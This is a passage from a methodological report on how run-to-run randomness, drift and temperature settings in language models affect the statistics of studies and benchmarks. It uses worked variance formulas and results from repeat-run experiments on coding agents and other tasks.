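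Such a split becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. If two runs had a 10 percent chance at each turn of differing enough to change the analyst's next question, the chance of at least one split over five turns would be 41 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 would help only until the first difference, because after that the model would be answering different questions. An analyst who knows the market well may notice that the smaller figure covers only online sales and ask for the total, which would bring the conversations back together. Whether people mostly widen or narrow these differences is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on their expertise.

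Agents go through a similar process without a person. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the surrounding software interprets the agent's text as an action and feeds the result into the next step. In their example of the customer-support agent and the refund dispute, the made-up probabilities for the agent's first action are 63.7 percent for looking up the order, 20.2 percent for passing the case to a human, 14.2 percent for asking a clarifying question and 1.9 percent for refusing the request.

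With those figures, two runs would begin with the same action only 47 percent of the time. Halving the temperature to 0.5 would raise this to 76 percent. In another of their examples, one run searches a database for active customers while another searches for active and pending ones. The two queries differ by only a few tokens but return different records, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on those records. These examples explain how runs can diverge, but because the numbers are invented, they can't be used to estimate how often real agents do.

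Tools also add variation. Two runs may send the same query and get different results because someone has updated the database in between, and setting a seed doesn't prevent this. A researcher can save a tool's responses and replay them in a later run.

### Random variation and drift

Random variation scatters results around a stable average. Drift is a change in that average that occurs when the provider changes the model or the system around it. More runs average out random variation but not drift, because every run after the change has the new behaviour.

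Pinned versions, which are model releases that the provider promises not to change, protect against the most obvious kind of drift. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a given model ID will stay the same. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this has applied to short names such as claude-sonnet-4-6, which many people wrongly assume always lead to the newest version. Some older short names do work that way, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which is an alias for the latest dated release of that model. OpenAI uses aliases too, and its *Changelog* says that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. A researcher who uses an alias lets the provider decide which model answers.

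Providers eventually retire pinned versions. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-5.1 used in the date study on 1 April 2027, and after that nobody will be able to repeat that part of the experiment.

Fixed weights also don't guarantee fixed behaviour. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company loaded the same unchanging file onto every server. He added, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." Anthropic now acknowledges that updates to the software that routes requests, screens them for safety or samples tokens occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, even when the weights are the same.

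The differences are not always minor. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude's replies to three faults in its serving infrastructure. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A study run during those weeks could have named the exact model version and still measured a faulty service.

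A user who gets one bad reply can't tell whether drift or chance caused it. Suppose a fixed prompt produced forecasts that averaged 72 points in March, with a standard deviation of 6 between runs. A single forecast that scored 66 in April would be unremarkable. But if fifty runs averaged 72 in March and fifty averaged 69 in April, the difference would have a standard error of only 1.2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher would still need to spread each set of runs over several days, because a different date in the system prompt could also cause the difference.

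## How run variance affects a comparison

Run variance adds error to any comparison that involves an LLM. A few formulas give the amount for each study design.

### The variance of each arm

In the invented sales study, an analyst's mark in the chatbot arm has three parts:

mark = μ + p + r

Here μ is the average mark over all the analysts and runs that the study could have had, p is how far this analyst stands above or below other analysts, and r is the luck of the run. The expert's marking errors and the analyst's good and bad days count as part of p. Let σp and σr be the standard deviations of p and r. If p and r are independent, a single mark has variance σp² + σr². When n analysts have a session each, their average mark has variance

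(σp² + σr²) / n

In a shared-output design, n raters mark k outputs, and p stands for how generous a rater is. Every rater brings a new p, but r takes only k different values, because everyone who marks the same output shares its luck. If each output gets the same number of raters, the average has variance

σp² / n + σr² / k

Recruiting more raters shrinks σp²/n and leaves σr²/k as it was. Only more outputs can reduce that part.

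Suppose σp is 10 points in both arms, σr is 8 points and each arm has ten people. These numbers are invented, and only repeat-run experiments can show how large run variance is on real tasks. The standard error of the difference between the arms is the square root of the sum of the variances of their averages. If every run were equally good, each average would have variance 100/10 = 10, and the standard error would be √20, or 4.47 points. With run variance, the chatbot arm's average has variance (100 + 64)/10 = 16.4, and the standard error rises to √26.4, or 5.14 points. Bringing the standard error back to 4.47 takes 32 percent more participants, or about 13 in each arm instead of ten.

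The researcher doesn't need to know σr to get this right, because the ten marks already scatter by about 12.8 points (the square root of 164).

The example assumes that the chatbot doesn't change how much analysts differ from one another. If it helps weak analysts more than strong ones, σp will be smaller in the chatbot arm. If σp were 6 in that arm, a single mark would have variance 36 + 64 = 100, the same as in the unaided arm, and the trial would need no extra participants. If strong analysts make better use of the chatbot, σp could instead be larger in the chatbot arm.

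### One output for everyone

Now suppose the researchers send the prompt to the chatbot once. Ten experts mark the forecast it returns, and ten other experts mark a forecast that an analyst wrote. Marks vary between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as between analysts. The chatbot arm's average has variance 100/10 + 64/1 = 74, and the standard error of the difference is √84, or 9.17.

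A researcher can't see this in the data. All ten marks in the chatbot arm are for the same text, so they scatter by only about 10 points, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.47. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level will call any difference larger than 1.96 × 4.47 = 8.8 points significant. If the chatbot and the analyst are equally good, a difference that large should occur 5 percent of the time, but because the true standard error is 9.17, it occurs 34 percent of the time.

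| Design | People per arm | Standard error the researcher computes | True standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sessions | 10 | 5.14 | 5.14 | 5% |
| One shared output | 10 | 4.47 | 9.17 | 34% |
| One shared output | 100 | 1.41 | 8.12 | 73% |

With 100 raters per arm, the true error barely falls but the computed error falls by more than two thirds, so the false-positive rate rises to 73 percent. The rate approaches 100 percent as the number of raters grows, because with enough raters almost any peculiarity of the one output will produce a significant result.

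These figures come from a z-test, which treats the standard deviations as known. A t-test, which estimates them from the data, would give about 32 percent instead of 34. The table also understates the false-positive rate because it ignores chance variation in the human forecast. If that forecast is also one draw from many possible ones, with the same standard deviation of 8, the false-positive rate with ten raters is about 47 percent.

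This is pseudoreplication, and survey statisticians have a formula for its cost. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, take it from the statistician Leslie Kish. If each output receives m marks, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent marks by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ is the share of the variance that marks for the same output have in common. In the example ρ is 64/164, or 0.39. With ten raters and one output the factor is 4.5, so the ten marks tell the researcher as much about the chatbot as 2.2 marks from separate sessions would. A hundred raters are worth 2.5 such marks, and no number of raters is worth more than 2.6.

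Having several outputs isn't enough if the analysis ignores which output each mark belongs to. When 100 raters divide ten outputs among themselves, each output again gets ten marks, so the factor is still 4.5. A researcher who treats the 100 marks as independent will get a false positive more than a quarter of the time.

The standard remedy is to group the marks by output and compute a clustered standard error, which allows for similarity within each group. The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to real scores from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. However, the method needs many groups. Didenko and colleagues mention a usual minimum of about 50, and put the false-positive rate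 at 8 to 12 percent, instead of 5, for panels of 11 to 20. The method can't work with one output per arm, because a single output can't show how outputs differ.

### Words, photographs and outputs as samples

In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized how psychologists generalized to new stimuli when they analysed experiments on language. A researcher might show thirty people twenty nouns and twenty verbs to test whether people read nouns faster. The researcher would then treat the people as a sample from a population, but the words as fixed, as if no other nouns or verbs existed. On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

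In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that allowed for only one source of sampling gave false positives, in extreme cases, at least ten times as often as intended. The 73 percent in the table above is nearly 15 times the intended rate, but a design with a single shared output is about as extreme as possible. They also found that two tests that allow for both people and words were very conservative when the words hardly differed, or when the effect hardly varied from person to person. Researchers who correct for interchangeable stimuli therefore lose some power without any benefit.

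Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, extended the argument to experiments that use pictures of people. For example, a test of implicit attitudes may show participants photographs of particular Black and white individuals. The researchers could have picked other photographs, but analysts rarely account for this. Treating stimuli as a random factor means modeling them as draws from a larger population, as analysts already do with participants.

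*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, by the same three researchers, shows that when every participant responds to every stimulus, power typically approaches a ceiling below 100 percent as the number of participants grows. The ceiling depends on the stimuli and may be low. In the sales example, suppose the chatbot's true advantage is six points, and the researcher somehow knows σr and uses the correct standard error. With one output, that error can never fall below 8 points, so even a million raters would give a power of only about 12 percent. Ten outputs would raise the ceiling to 66 percent.

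This advice is usually easier to follow in research on AI than in psychology. Wells and Windschitl concede that it is often hard or impossible to say what population a stimulus comes from, let alone sample from it at random. For example, nobody has a list of all the faces that could have appeared in an experiment. With AI, a given prompt, model and set of settings define a population of outputs, and sending the prompt again draws another output from it.

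The usual analysis of a shared output is valid for a narrower question. Wolsiefer explains in an article on implicit measures that when an analysis ignores variation between stimuli, its results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Such results are enough for a publisher choosing between two finished texts.

Studies that compare only one example from each group can reach conflicting results, as happened in research on child witnesses. Several teams showed mock jurors a video of either a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony. Some found that jurors believed the child less, some found no difference and some found that they believed the child more. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 42 witnesses (14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults) and had seven jurors rate each one. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age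 than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had therefore depended mostly on which child and which adult each team filmed.

Using two stimuli of each kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose a study compares two chatbot forecasts with two human forecasts, and the two kinds are equally good on average. Wells and Windschitl's reasoning about witnesses gives a one-in-three chance that both forecasts of one kind are better than both of the other. With enough raters, that pattern will look like a reliable difference that has already been replicated once.

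Researchers also easily overlook that a study has only one example of each category it compares. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which one man and one woman asked 1,020 people for directions. People helped the man more often, and the researcher concluded that gender made the difference. When the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15 percent of faculty members objected that the study needed more men and women. When it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63 percent did. The labels "AI-written forecasts" and "human-written forecasts" hide the same flaw in a paper that tests a single chatbot output, which readers would notice more easily if it were called "the forecast that the chatbot returned on Tuesday afternoon".

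### The objection that people vary too

A sceptic might argue that run variance is not special to AI. An analyst who writes the same forecast on two mornings will write it differently each time, and nobody expects trials to measure that variation. Researchers assign people to arms at random so that such differences even out, and the standard error accounts for the rest.

In an own-session design, where each analyst runs their own chatbot session, the standard error already includes run variance. Each analyst contributes one morning's work and one set of runs, so the scatter between analysts reflects chance variation in both. The fact that the chatbot might have answered differently is therefore not reason alone to dismiss such a trial.

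In a shared-output design, randomly assigning raters spreads generous and harsh raters evenly across the arms, but it can't average out differences in forecast quality between runs, because there is only one chatbot forecast. The same problem would arise in a trial of two teaching methods in which one teacher used the first method with a hundred pupils and another teacher used the second. Even if the pupils were assigned at random, the effect of the method couldn't be separated from the effect of the teacher. Few readers would accept a trial with one teacher per method, because teachers vary too.

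Outputs from separate sessions can also vary together. If all the analysts work on the same day, the date in the system prompt or a fault in the provider's service may shift all their outputs in the same direction. If this shared shift has a standard deviation of σd, it adds σd² to the variance of the chatbot arm's average, whatever the number of participants. With a σd of 2 points, the standard error in the ten-person example rises from 5.14 to 5.51, which hardly matters, but with 100 people in each arm it rises from 1.62 to 2.58. A larger trial therefore has more to gain from spreading its sessions over several days.

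### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Even when the standard error is correct, small studies can mislead readers who pay attention only to significant results. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, suggest asking what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times with the same design. Let D be the true difference and s the standard error. For a normally distributed estimate tested at the 5 percent level,

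power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The final term is the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the power gives what Gelman and Carlin call the Type S (sign) error rate, the share of significant results that point the wrong way. Their exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference.

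Suppose the chatbot truly adds three points to an analyst's mark, and a trial has ten people per arm with separate sessions, so that the standard error, s, is 5.14 points. The trial's power is about 9 percent. An estimate must be at least 10.1 points in absolute size to be significant, so every significant estimate is more than three times the size of the true effect. Significant estimates average about 12.4 points in absolute size, four times the true effect, and 6 percent of them have the wrong sign. If journals publish only the significant trials, readers will conclude that the chatbot adds about 12 points.

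Run variance causes only a little of the low power and the inflation of significant estimates. Without it, the power would be about 10 percent, and significant estimates would still be at least 2.9 times too large. Ten people per arm are too few to detect a three-point difference. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 175 people per arm without run variance and about 230 with it.

Gelman and Carlin find that significant estimates become seriously exaggerated when power falls below about 50 percent, and that wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent. At 80 percent power, significant estimates are only 12 percent too large on average. In one of their real examples, a study reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had shown support for President Obama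 moving by only seven points throughout the 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took two points as a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had 6 percent power, and a significant result had a 24 percent chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

The calculation depends on D, which has to come from evidence outside the study. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, since that estimate may be exaggerated. Outside evidence on AI assistance is hard to find, because an effect measured with last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, so it makes sense to try a range of values for D.

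Some methodologists doubt that researchers should use these measures at all. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting results, and that testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size is more coherent. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as now seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in the calculations, and points out that the 2014 article recommended them much more forcefully. This dispute is about research practice, and a calculation with an assumed D still shows how badly selecting for significance distorts a literature of underpowered studies. A test against a minimum effect would also be just as misleading as an ordinary test if it used the standard error of 4.47 when the true one is 9.17.

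Significant results in the wrong direction are much more common when all the raters in an arm judge the same output. If the chatbot's true advantage is three points and ten raters per arm judge one text each, the usual test has a 26 percent chance of a significant result in the chatbot's favour and a 10 percent chance of one against it. With 100 raters per arm, the chances are 51 and 24 percent. Wells and Windschitl call such a reversal a diametrical error and point out that recruiting more participants makes it more likely. With a shared output, a large sample and a tiny p-value are therefore no reassurance that the direction is right.

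### When a varying treatment has a definite effect

The variance formulas require "the effect of the chatbot" to be meaningful even though every analyst receives different text. VanderWeele and Hernan use surgery to explain when that is reasonable. A hospital has three surgeons of unequal skill, so an operation comes in three versions. One can ask how patients would do under surgeon 2, or how they would do if all of them had surgery, each with the surgeon they would ordinarily get. The second answer is an average over surgeons, and it is more useful for patients who can't choose who operates.

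A person who opens a chatbot can't choose the run either. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the ordinary comparison between arms estimates this average effect, even if the researcher never records who got which version. The proof requires that the analysis adjust for the usual confounders and for anything that influences both who gets the treatment and which version they get. In the surgery example, a patient's health plan might influence both. In a survey of people who already use AI at work, a paid subscription might lead people to use the chatbot more and also give them a better model. A randomized trial has no such common causes, because the researchers assign the chatbot at random.

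An own-session trial, in which each participant runs the model separately, therefore meets the condition. In a shared-output study, every participant sees output from the same run, so recruiting more participants won't show how the results would differ with output from another run.

The average effect holds only for the mix of versions people were getting at the time. VanderWeele and Hernan write that a claim like "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions. If a hospital hires new surgeons, the old average for its operations no longer applies. The same happens in a chatbot trial when the model drifts, because the outputs then come from a new population.

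Drift during a trial also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the chatbot adds six points before an update and two points after it, and half the participants in each arm take part before the update. The trial will estimate an effect of four points. That is the correct average for the period, but it is not the effect of either model, and everyone who uses the chatbot afterwards will gain two points. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* similarly warns that when a treatment has several versions, the variety can affect how well an estimate carries over to new settings, in ways that are hard to predict. Breastfeeding, for example, may last for weeks or months and may or may not include bottles.

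### Why lowering the temperature can increase the error

In a model-only arm, tasks take the place of people. If the model attempts n tasks K times each, its average score has variance

(σt² + σr²/K) / n

where σt is the standard deviation of the tasks' true average scores, and σr² is the run variance averaged over tasks. Extra runs shrink σr²/K but do nothing about σt², which reflects which tasks happened to be in the test.

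Pseudoreplication in this layout means computing a standard error from all n × K answers as if they were independent, which Miller warns against. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the correct variance formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, but earlier in the paper they recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of answers. One of their experiments used 50 tasks with 64 runs of each. If an agent succeeded half the time on such a test, and three fifths of the variance lay between tasks, dividing by the total number of answers would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct figure for a claim about that kind of task in general would be 5.5 points.

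Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to eliminate the run variance, σr², unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the run variance averages 1/6.

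At temperature 0 the model always gives the more probable answer. It always gets a question right if it used to get it right 60 percent of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 40 percent of the time. Half the questions now score 1 and the other half score 0. This eliminates the run variance but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, and repeating the runs cannot reduce that variance.

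| Setting in Miller's example | Variance between questions | Run variance left after averaging | Total per question | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one run | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Temperature 1, ten runs | 1/12 | 1/60 | 1/10 | 3.2 points |
| Temperature 0, any number of runs | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

In this example, using temperature 0 doesn't change the precision of a study that runs each question only once. A study that runs each question several times is less precise at temperature 0 than it would be if it averaged runs at a higher temperature, because at temperature 0 every run returns the same answer.

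Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. In a separate example of Miller's, the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because the probability is below one half for only a quarter of the questions. Didenko and colleagues mix up the two examples, pairing this shift in the average with the other example's rise in variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With a single run per question, the total variance here falls from 2/9 to 3/16. The researcher gets a slightly steadier estimate, but of a score that is about eight percentage points too high for anyone who uses the model at temperature 1.

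Both examples are deliberately simple. Real answers contain many tokens, and greedy decoding may not produce the model's most probable answer, so the size of the effect will differ from task to task. Miller's reasoning also assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger set. If only these particular questions matter, the variance between them is irrelevant and temperature 0 does remove most of the chance variation, but the shift in the average remains.

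In a shared-output design, a forecast generated at temperature 0 is repeatable, but it is still a single text and may not be typical. Any difference between it and the average forecast at ordinary settings becomes a fixed bias in the comparison, and adding raters or more runs at temperature 0 can't reveal that bias.

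## How much results change when runs are repeated

Researchers who send a model the same input many times can compare the text it returns, the answer inside the text, or the overall score for a set of answers. The text usually changes most and the score least. In Xin and colleagues' maths test, the wording often changed, the final answer rarely did, and total accuracy hardly moved. A figure for how "inconsistent" a model is therefore means little unless readers know which of these the researchers measured.

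### Early experiments

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-Determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, first circulated in 2023, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT several times and ran the returned programs on the same tests. On roughly half to three quarters of the problems, depending on the benchmark, no two programs produced the same test output. This measure compares the programs' output rather than their code, so programs written differently can still match. It is still strict, because two wrong programs that fail in different ways count as a disagreement.

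Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, which appeared in a 2025 workshop's proceedings, tested settings that should have removed the variation. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, and ran every set ten times. They introduced two agreement rates:

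- TARr@N is the percentage of questions on which all N runs return exactly the same text.
- TARa@N is the percentage on which all N runs give the same answer, right or wrong, after software has extracted it from the text.

The two rates can differ greatly. On questions about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o never returned identical text in all ten runs, so its TARr@10 was 0, but its TARa@10 was 95.2 percent. On college maths, its TARa@10 was only 50 percent. Both rates also fall as N grows, so rates for different numbers of runs are not comparable. If each run had a 99 percent chance of giving the usual answer, ten runs would all agree on about 90 percent of questions and fifty runs on about 61 percent.

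Accuracy varied less than the answers did, but on some tasks the best and worst of the ten runs were still 5 to 15 points apart. The gap of up to 70 percent given in the abstract is between two hypothetical runs, one that gets a question right if any of the ten real runs did, and one that gets it wrong if any of the ten did. For Mixtral-8x7B on college maths, these hypothetical runs score 75 and 3 percent, and no real run came close to either score.

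Agreement between runs was lower when outputs were longer. This matters for research on written work because a one-page forecast is much longer than a multiple-choice answer.

### Which parts of the advice change

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured only differences in wording. Nicholson sent short requests, such as one for a haiku about rain, 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini and to a small Llama model. At temperature 0, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so nearly every run produced a new text.

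Nicholson takes 0.24 to mean that GPT-4o mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time, but the fraction is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, which doesn't show how often the output changes. Thirty runs with seven distinct texts would give 0.23 whether one text appeared 24 times or all seven were about equally common. Even thirty identical texts would give 0.03. The exact figures also deserve caution because the paper calls the Llama model version 3.1 in some places and version 3 in another.

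For a patient following a chatbot's exercise programme, changes to the exercises matter more than changes to the wording. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 1 to generate 20 programmes for each of six invented people, including a 70-year-old woman with knee arthritis and a healthy 30-year-old man who wanted more muscle. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorted the advice for the first four weeks into categories.

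| Part of the advice | Agreement among the 20 programmes for each person |
|---|---|
| Safety content | All four kinds of warning appeared every time |
| Aerobic intensity | 85 to 100 percent fell in the most common category |
| Resistance intensity | 70 to 95 percent fell in the most common category |
| Sessions per week | 35 to 65 percent had the most common schedule |

For the healthy man, 14 programmes recommended moderate weights and six recommended heavy ones, meaning at least 70 percent of the most he could lift once. For the four people with a medical condition, 10 to 25 percent of programmes described the resistance work too vaguely to classify. Lee calls the frequency of exercise consistent, but this seems generous because, for five of the six people, the most common schedule appeared in half the programmes or fewer.

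Pairs of programmes had average scores of 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so the measure largely did not detect these differences. Some of the apparent change may have come from the model that did the sorting.

Analytical work can vary more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight recent models the same 100 customer comments and asked for the main reasons for the feedback, the main complaints and the most wanted features. They requested ten runs of each question, matched themes with similar names, and calculated how much the lists differed between each pair of runs:

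theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average, 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, 0.88. A manager who asked Fable for the top five reasons on two mornings could thus expect about three of the five to change.

Measured churn depends heavily on how alike two names must be to count as a match. In a second set of Fable runs, it was 0.36 with a loose criterion and 0.81 with a strict one. Even 0.36 is large for a list that a company might use to set priorities. Churn fell sharply when an agent worked from categories and labels that a separate system had stored in advance. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, it was 0.10 for that agent and 0.77 for the model alone. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding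 the categories could bring the variation back. They measured only stability, so a list with low churn could still be wrong.

### 60,000 attempts at coding tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on agents. It used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. An agent has to change the code so that it passes automated tests. The experiment covered three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results), at its developer's recommended temperature and at 0. Running the 500 tasks ten times in each of these 12 set-ups produced 60,000 attempts.

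The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. In one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6 solved from 21.4 to 26.4 percent of the tasks. Many papers run an agent only once and report improvements of two or three points, which a lucky run could produce.

The standard deviation of a single run's score was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At temperature 0 it was 1.0 to 1.8, so the abstract's statement that it exceeds 1.5 even at temperature 0 is true of only about half of those set-ups. Temperature 0 never made the scores steadier. Ten runs are too few to show that it made them less steady, but it clearly did not make the agents repeatable.

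Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average, from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in one scaffold and from 34.4 to 19.2 percent in the other, while Devstral-2's barely changed. A researcher who chose temperature 0 for reproducibility would have made DeepSWE-preview look much weaker than it is in normal use.

Repeated runs diverged early. In one scaffold, pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1 percent of the attempt. The paper also describes two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 on a task involving Paginator, a part of the web framework Django. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run proposed searching for Paginator and the other proposed checking Django's source code. The first looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be, put its change in the wrong place and failed.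 The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

An early difference between runs doesn't usually decide the outcome. Almost all pairs of runs diverged early, but most must still have ended with the same result, because otherwise the total scores would have varied more.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose researchers run N tasks m times each, and the agent succeeds on task i in cᵢ of its runs. Then

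pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single task that an agent solved in six of ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87 percent, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33 percent. With k = 1 both measures equal the average success rate. Atil and colleagues' two imaginary runs are pass@10 and pass^10 under other names.

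| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, recommended temperature | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, recommended temperature | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview can therefore solve more than half of these problems, but it reliably solves fewer than one in six. The largest gain from extra attempts across the 12 set-ups was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in its weaker scaffold.

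Newer models show similar gaps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models (2026)* reports five runs of 17 engineering tasks, in which Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5 percent when at least one of three programs had to be correct (pass@3) and 77.1 percent when all three did (pass^3). A study that kept only the best of three programs would therefore overstate how reliable the model is for an engineer who needs a correct program every time.

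### From 500 tasks to 20

Few studies of AI-assisted work have 500 tasks. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the overall score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With 20 tasks instead of 500, it would be five times as large, rising from 1.5 points to 7.5. About 95 percent of single runs would then fall within 15 points, or three tasks, of the agent's true average on those tasks. The difference between two such agents' single-run scores would have a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

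Other repeat-run experiments allow a check, because their published results often contain enough to calculate run variance. If a model has probability p of passing a task, and a pass is scored as 1 and a fail as 0, its run variance on that task is p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, this equals pass@1 minus pass^2, or half the chance that two runs of the same task disagree.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide (2026)* reran four models at temperature 0 on 6,596 reworded versions of grade-school maths problems, and between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the outcomes changed. In *CRM-Agent-Bench (2026)*, which tests agents in business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 30 outcomes changed, 15 in each direction. *FinancialAuditBench (2026)* gives results for eight runs of each model. *Unsatz (2026)*, a test of scientific discovery, includes three runs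 of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 20 problems. The table converts all of these results to a test of 20 tasks, each run once.

| Experiment | Kind of task | Standard deviation on 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | Grade-school maths at temperature 0 | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Work in business software | 3.7 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Fixing software | 3.5 to 9.0 points |
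| *FinancialAuditBench* | Auditing | 5.5 to 8.7 points |
| *Unsatz* | Scientific discovery | 7.9 points |

The 7.5-point estimate fits difficult tasks fairly well, including for models released long after those in the coding experiment. Because *Unsatz* really did use 20 problems, its raw scores show what this looks like in practice. GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13 of them, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. With one run each, researchers could have found GPT ahead by 13 to 8 or Claude ahead by 12 to 11. (The random noise in the problems' data also changed between runs, so not all of this variation came from the models.)

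Results varied much less in other small tests. *HEPToolBench 1.2 (2026)* has 28 main tasks in which models operate particle physics software. Scaling up the coding result would predict a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, but the average standard deviation across ten set-ups, each run five times, was 1.3. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions (2026)* reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points over five runs of a full question set, and the ranking of the models never changed. A single run may be enough for short questions with definite answers.

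The calculation also assumes that nothing shifts the results on all the tasks at once. If part of the 1.5 points came from a shared cause, such as a change in server load, that part wouldn't grow as the test got smaller, and 7.5 would be an overestimate.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times researchers need to run each agent on the full benchmark for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they need nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These numbers apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, because researchers cannot tell from repeated runs how the agents would do on other tasks.

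### Tasks that swing between success and failure

An agent's total score can stay steady from run to run while its scores on individual tasks change a lot. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 office jobs that usually involved several programs, and gave partial credit for each job. They restored the software to the same state before every run. One job was to approve an expense claim, record the payment in the accounts and log the work in a customer database. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 out of 1 in three successive runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro never scored above 0.10.

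On another job, a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68. A study that used either job as its only task could have found the model nearly competent or useless, depending on the run. Doubao was perfectly consistent on the expense claim only because it failed in every run.

Shi and colleagues chose these jobs to illustrate the problem, so the jobs don't show what is typical. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

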